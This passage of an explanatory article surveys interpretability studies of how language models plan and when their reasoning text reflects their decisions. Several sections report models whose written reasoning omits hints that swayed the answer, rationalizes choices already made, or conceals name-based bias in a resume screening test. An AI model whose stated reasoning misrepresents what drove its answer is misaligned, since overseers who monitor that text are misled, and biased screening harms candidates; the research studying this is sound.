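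They tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Setting features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is the more common article.

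Another prompt is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". To choose "is" over "are", the model has to subtract before it writes the verb, so the result appears in the text only after the model has used it. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The rhyme result doesn't carry over to all models. The larger Qwen-3 models completed more than half of 985 couplets with a correct rhyme and often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but they seldom shaped the line around it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and more clearly in larger ones. When they replaced the activations there, only Gemma-3-27B depended on them, so the other models apparently didn't use the information at that point.

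A model can take only a limited number of steps without writing. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind to measure the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read, such as a written token. For GPT-3, this path is 192 stages long. Even a short path can replace many written steps if training provides the right answer for every stage, as in the eight-layer models of He and colleagues, which tracked about 110 rearrangements in one pass.

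### Answers that are settled early

A model's activations may also encode its final answer long before the reasoning text states it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from unfinished reasoning text: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations; forced answering; and another language model that saw only the text and could say that no answer was apparent yet.

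On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, whereas the reader of the text caught up only later. On harder science questions from a test called GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved, where 0 means that they kept pace:

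| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In one recall question, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, but the text went through all four options three times. In a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at about the time a difference between two versions of the language came up in the text.

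Words that suggest a change of mind do appear more often in texts where the probe is less confident, though. In the 215 of 522 MMLU texts where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, only 2.0% of the steps reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization, compared with 4.5% in the others. But such steps did not reliably come before or after a change in the probe's prediction, and the order varied between models and tests. "Wait" therefore suggests that the answer is uncertain somewhere in the text, but it doesn't show where the answer changes.

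In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three smaller models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They kept only texts in which reasoning clearly raised the model's confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest single rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest, so one sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. In Gemma 4, this shift came after 13–23% of the text, depending on the test, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

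To see whether the rest of the text matters, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems by up to 5:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer after changes up to the decisive sentence | Same answer after changes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered 28% of the answers, so the researchers go too far when they call that text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no influence on the answer. Their comparison also favors their conclusion, because they deleted the later text when they corrupted the earlier part, which left the model no later text in which to detect the errors. And because they used forced answering, the sentence they identify as decisive may be a calculation whose result an earlier plan had made almost inevitable, as in the base-16 problem.

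A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only detect the next few words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined texts that mention a wrong candidate before the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe scored 0.966 at identifying the next candidate the text would mention, against 0.234 for a control. For the final answer, it scored only 0.221, hardly better than its control at 0.186. On MMLU questions, however, a probe that could use the whole preceding text of Qwen3-8B identified the final answer much better than the next mention. Boppana and colleagues used a similar kind of probe, so this problem may not apply to their results.

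Changing the activations gives better evidence than reading them. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. In some cases, a linear probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. This reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. At the upper end of that range, the text mostly follows a decision the model has already made. At the lower end, either the text can override the early signal or the probe's direction doesn't control the choice.

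### Influences that the text leaves out

Researchers often test whether reasoning text is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". Several studies, including one by Chen and others in 2025, found that hints can shift a model's answers even when the reasoning text never mentions them.

How often models mention a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a single rate for a model would mean little. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when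 asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

There are two explanations of how a hint affects a model's answer when the model doesn't mention it. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), a model that rationalizes a suggested answer must already have that answer before it writes the argument, so the text would justify a choice already made. Macar and colleagues argue instead that the hint nudges many small choices as the model writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step.

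They tested this on 40 MMLU questions where a hint raised the chance of a particular wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a text in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the text and let the model continue it 100 times. The more of the old text they kept, the more frequent the hinted answer became, usually without a jump at any one sentence. If the model had simply carried a fixed decision from the hint to the end, removing the hint should have restored the usual answers.

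The hint therefore influenced the text, although the model didn't write that it did. The model also backtracked less when a hint was present, writing "Wait" 30% less often. This supports the nudging account, although it doesn't rule out an early preference. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites Mirtaheri and Belkin, who detected hint-driven reasoning from activations before the model wrote anything, at least as well as a monitor that read the full text.

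Names on resumes can have the same kind of hidden influence. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose resumes differed only in the name. The model chose to interview candidates with names typical of Black women and of White men at different rates, and on average its choice of sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference. For instance, calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. The name's effect through the sentences was statistically significant for five of eight resumes. A reader of one text would see an ordinary argument about qualifications and would have to compare many texts to detect the name's influence.

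### When the exit test keeps failing

Sometimes a model repeats a phrase or paragraph until it reaches the maximum length. The generation loop's usual exit condition, producing the end token, is never met. Induction heads may contribute, because they raise the score of whatever token followed the same words earlier, and the end token has never followed those words.

Readers can see the repetition in the text but not why the exit test fails, because the text shows only that another token was chosen each time, not how probable the end token was. If that probability stayed at 1 in 10,000, a model using random sampling would continue for 10,000 more tokens on average, and 37% of runs would continue even longer.

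A repeated paragraph is also weaker evidence of an endless loop than a repeated state in an ordinary program. The model's input is longer after the second copy than after the first, so the model may still stop repeating itself. Reaching the length limit doesn't prove repetition either, since the model may have needed more tokens to finish. *DoubtLess* (2026), which tests ways to shorten reasoning, reports the share of runs that reach the limit separately from accuracy. It also counts the tokens that models write after the correct answer first appears, a milder case in which the model leaves the loop too late.

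### When tools choose the next step

An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out actions, such as running code or searching the web, and adds the results to the text. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests. If they pass, it writes a summary, and if one fails, it edits the code and runs them again. This loop can repeat hundreds of times.

A tool result can be a clearer decision point than a word the model writes, because it comes from outside the network. An earlier forward pass may have predicted that a test would fail, but it could affect the result only through the code the model wrote. An analyst can replace the test's error message with a success message and see whether the agent stops.

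The decision to call the tool is less visible. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that linear probes could predict tool calls from most layers and token positions in nearly every model tested. The probes scored at least 0.4 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so their predictions were informative but far from certain.

Tools also make resampling harder. Without tools, a model's weights and tokens determine its whole state, so researchers can restart it from any sentence. An agent may have changed files or sent messages, so the same text can lead to different results. To repeat a step fairly, researchers have to restore everything the tools can access as well as the text.

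### Drawing the graph

Bogdan and colleagues built a website that draws a reasoning text as a graph, with sentences as nodes and arrows to the later sentences they affect. This graph is closer to a data-flow graph than to a control-flow graph, because it shows which steps in a single run use the results of others. It has no arrows back to earlier nodes, because rechecking a step adds a new sentence.

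To draw a control-flow graph, an analyst would have to sample many runs, merge sentences with the same meaning into one node, and draw an arrow wherever one node follows another. Separate runs have enough in common to make this plausible. Scalena and colleagues compared the intermediate answers that gpt-oss-20b considered in different attempts at the same mathematics problem. For a typical pair of attempts, 71% of the intermediate answers that appeared in at least one attempt appeared in both.

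Such a graph would show the main plans, the points where the model backtracks, the effects of tool results and how often each route occurs, but building it would take a lot of computation. Studying one text would take roughly 30 million tokens, with 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences and an average of about 2,100 tokens per continuation. Even then, a route that the model takes 1% of the time would be missing from 37% of such sets of 100 continuations.

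The graph would also put some decisions in the wrong place. If a model has settled on a tool call before it starts reasoning, the branch would appear at the sentence that announces the call. A hint or a name could change how often the model takes each arrow, but no node would show why. Merging sentences also loses information, because the next token depends on the entire text, not only the latest sentence. Two runs that both reach "Let me check this" may then check different things. Kinder addresses the same problem in interpreters by tracking the virtual program counter, but nobody has identified such a counter for ordinary reasoning text.

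In the texts that Bogdan and colleagues studied, sentences averaged 29 tokens. Each node of the graph would therefore stand for about 29 forward passes through 48 layers, and an analyst would still have to work out how those passes produced the sentence.
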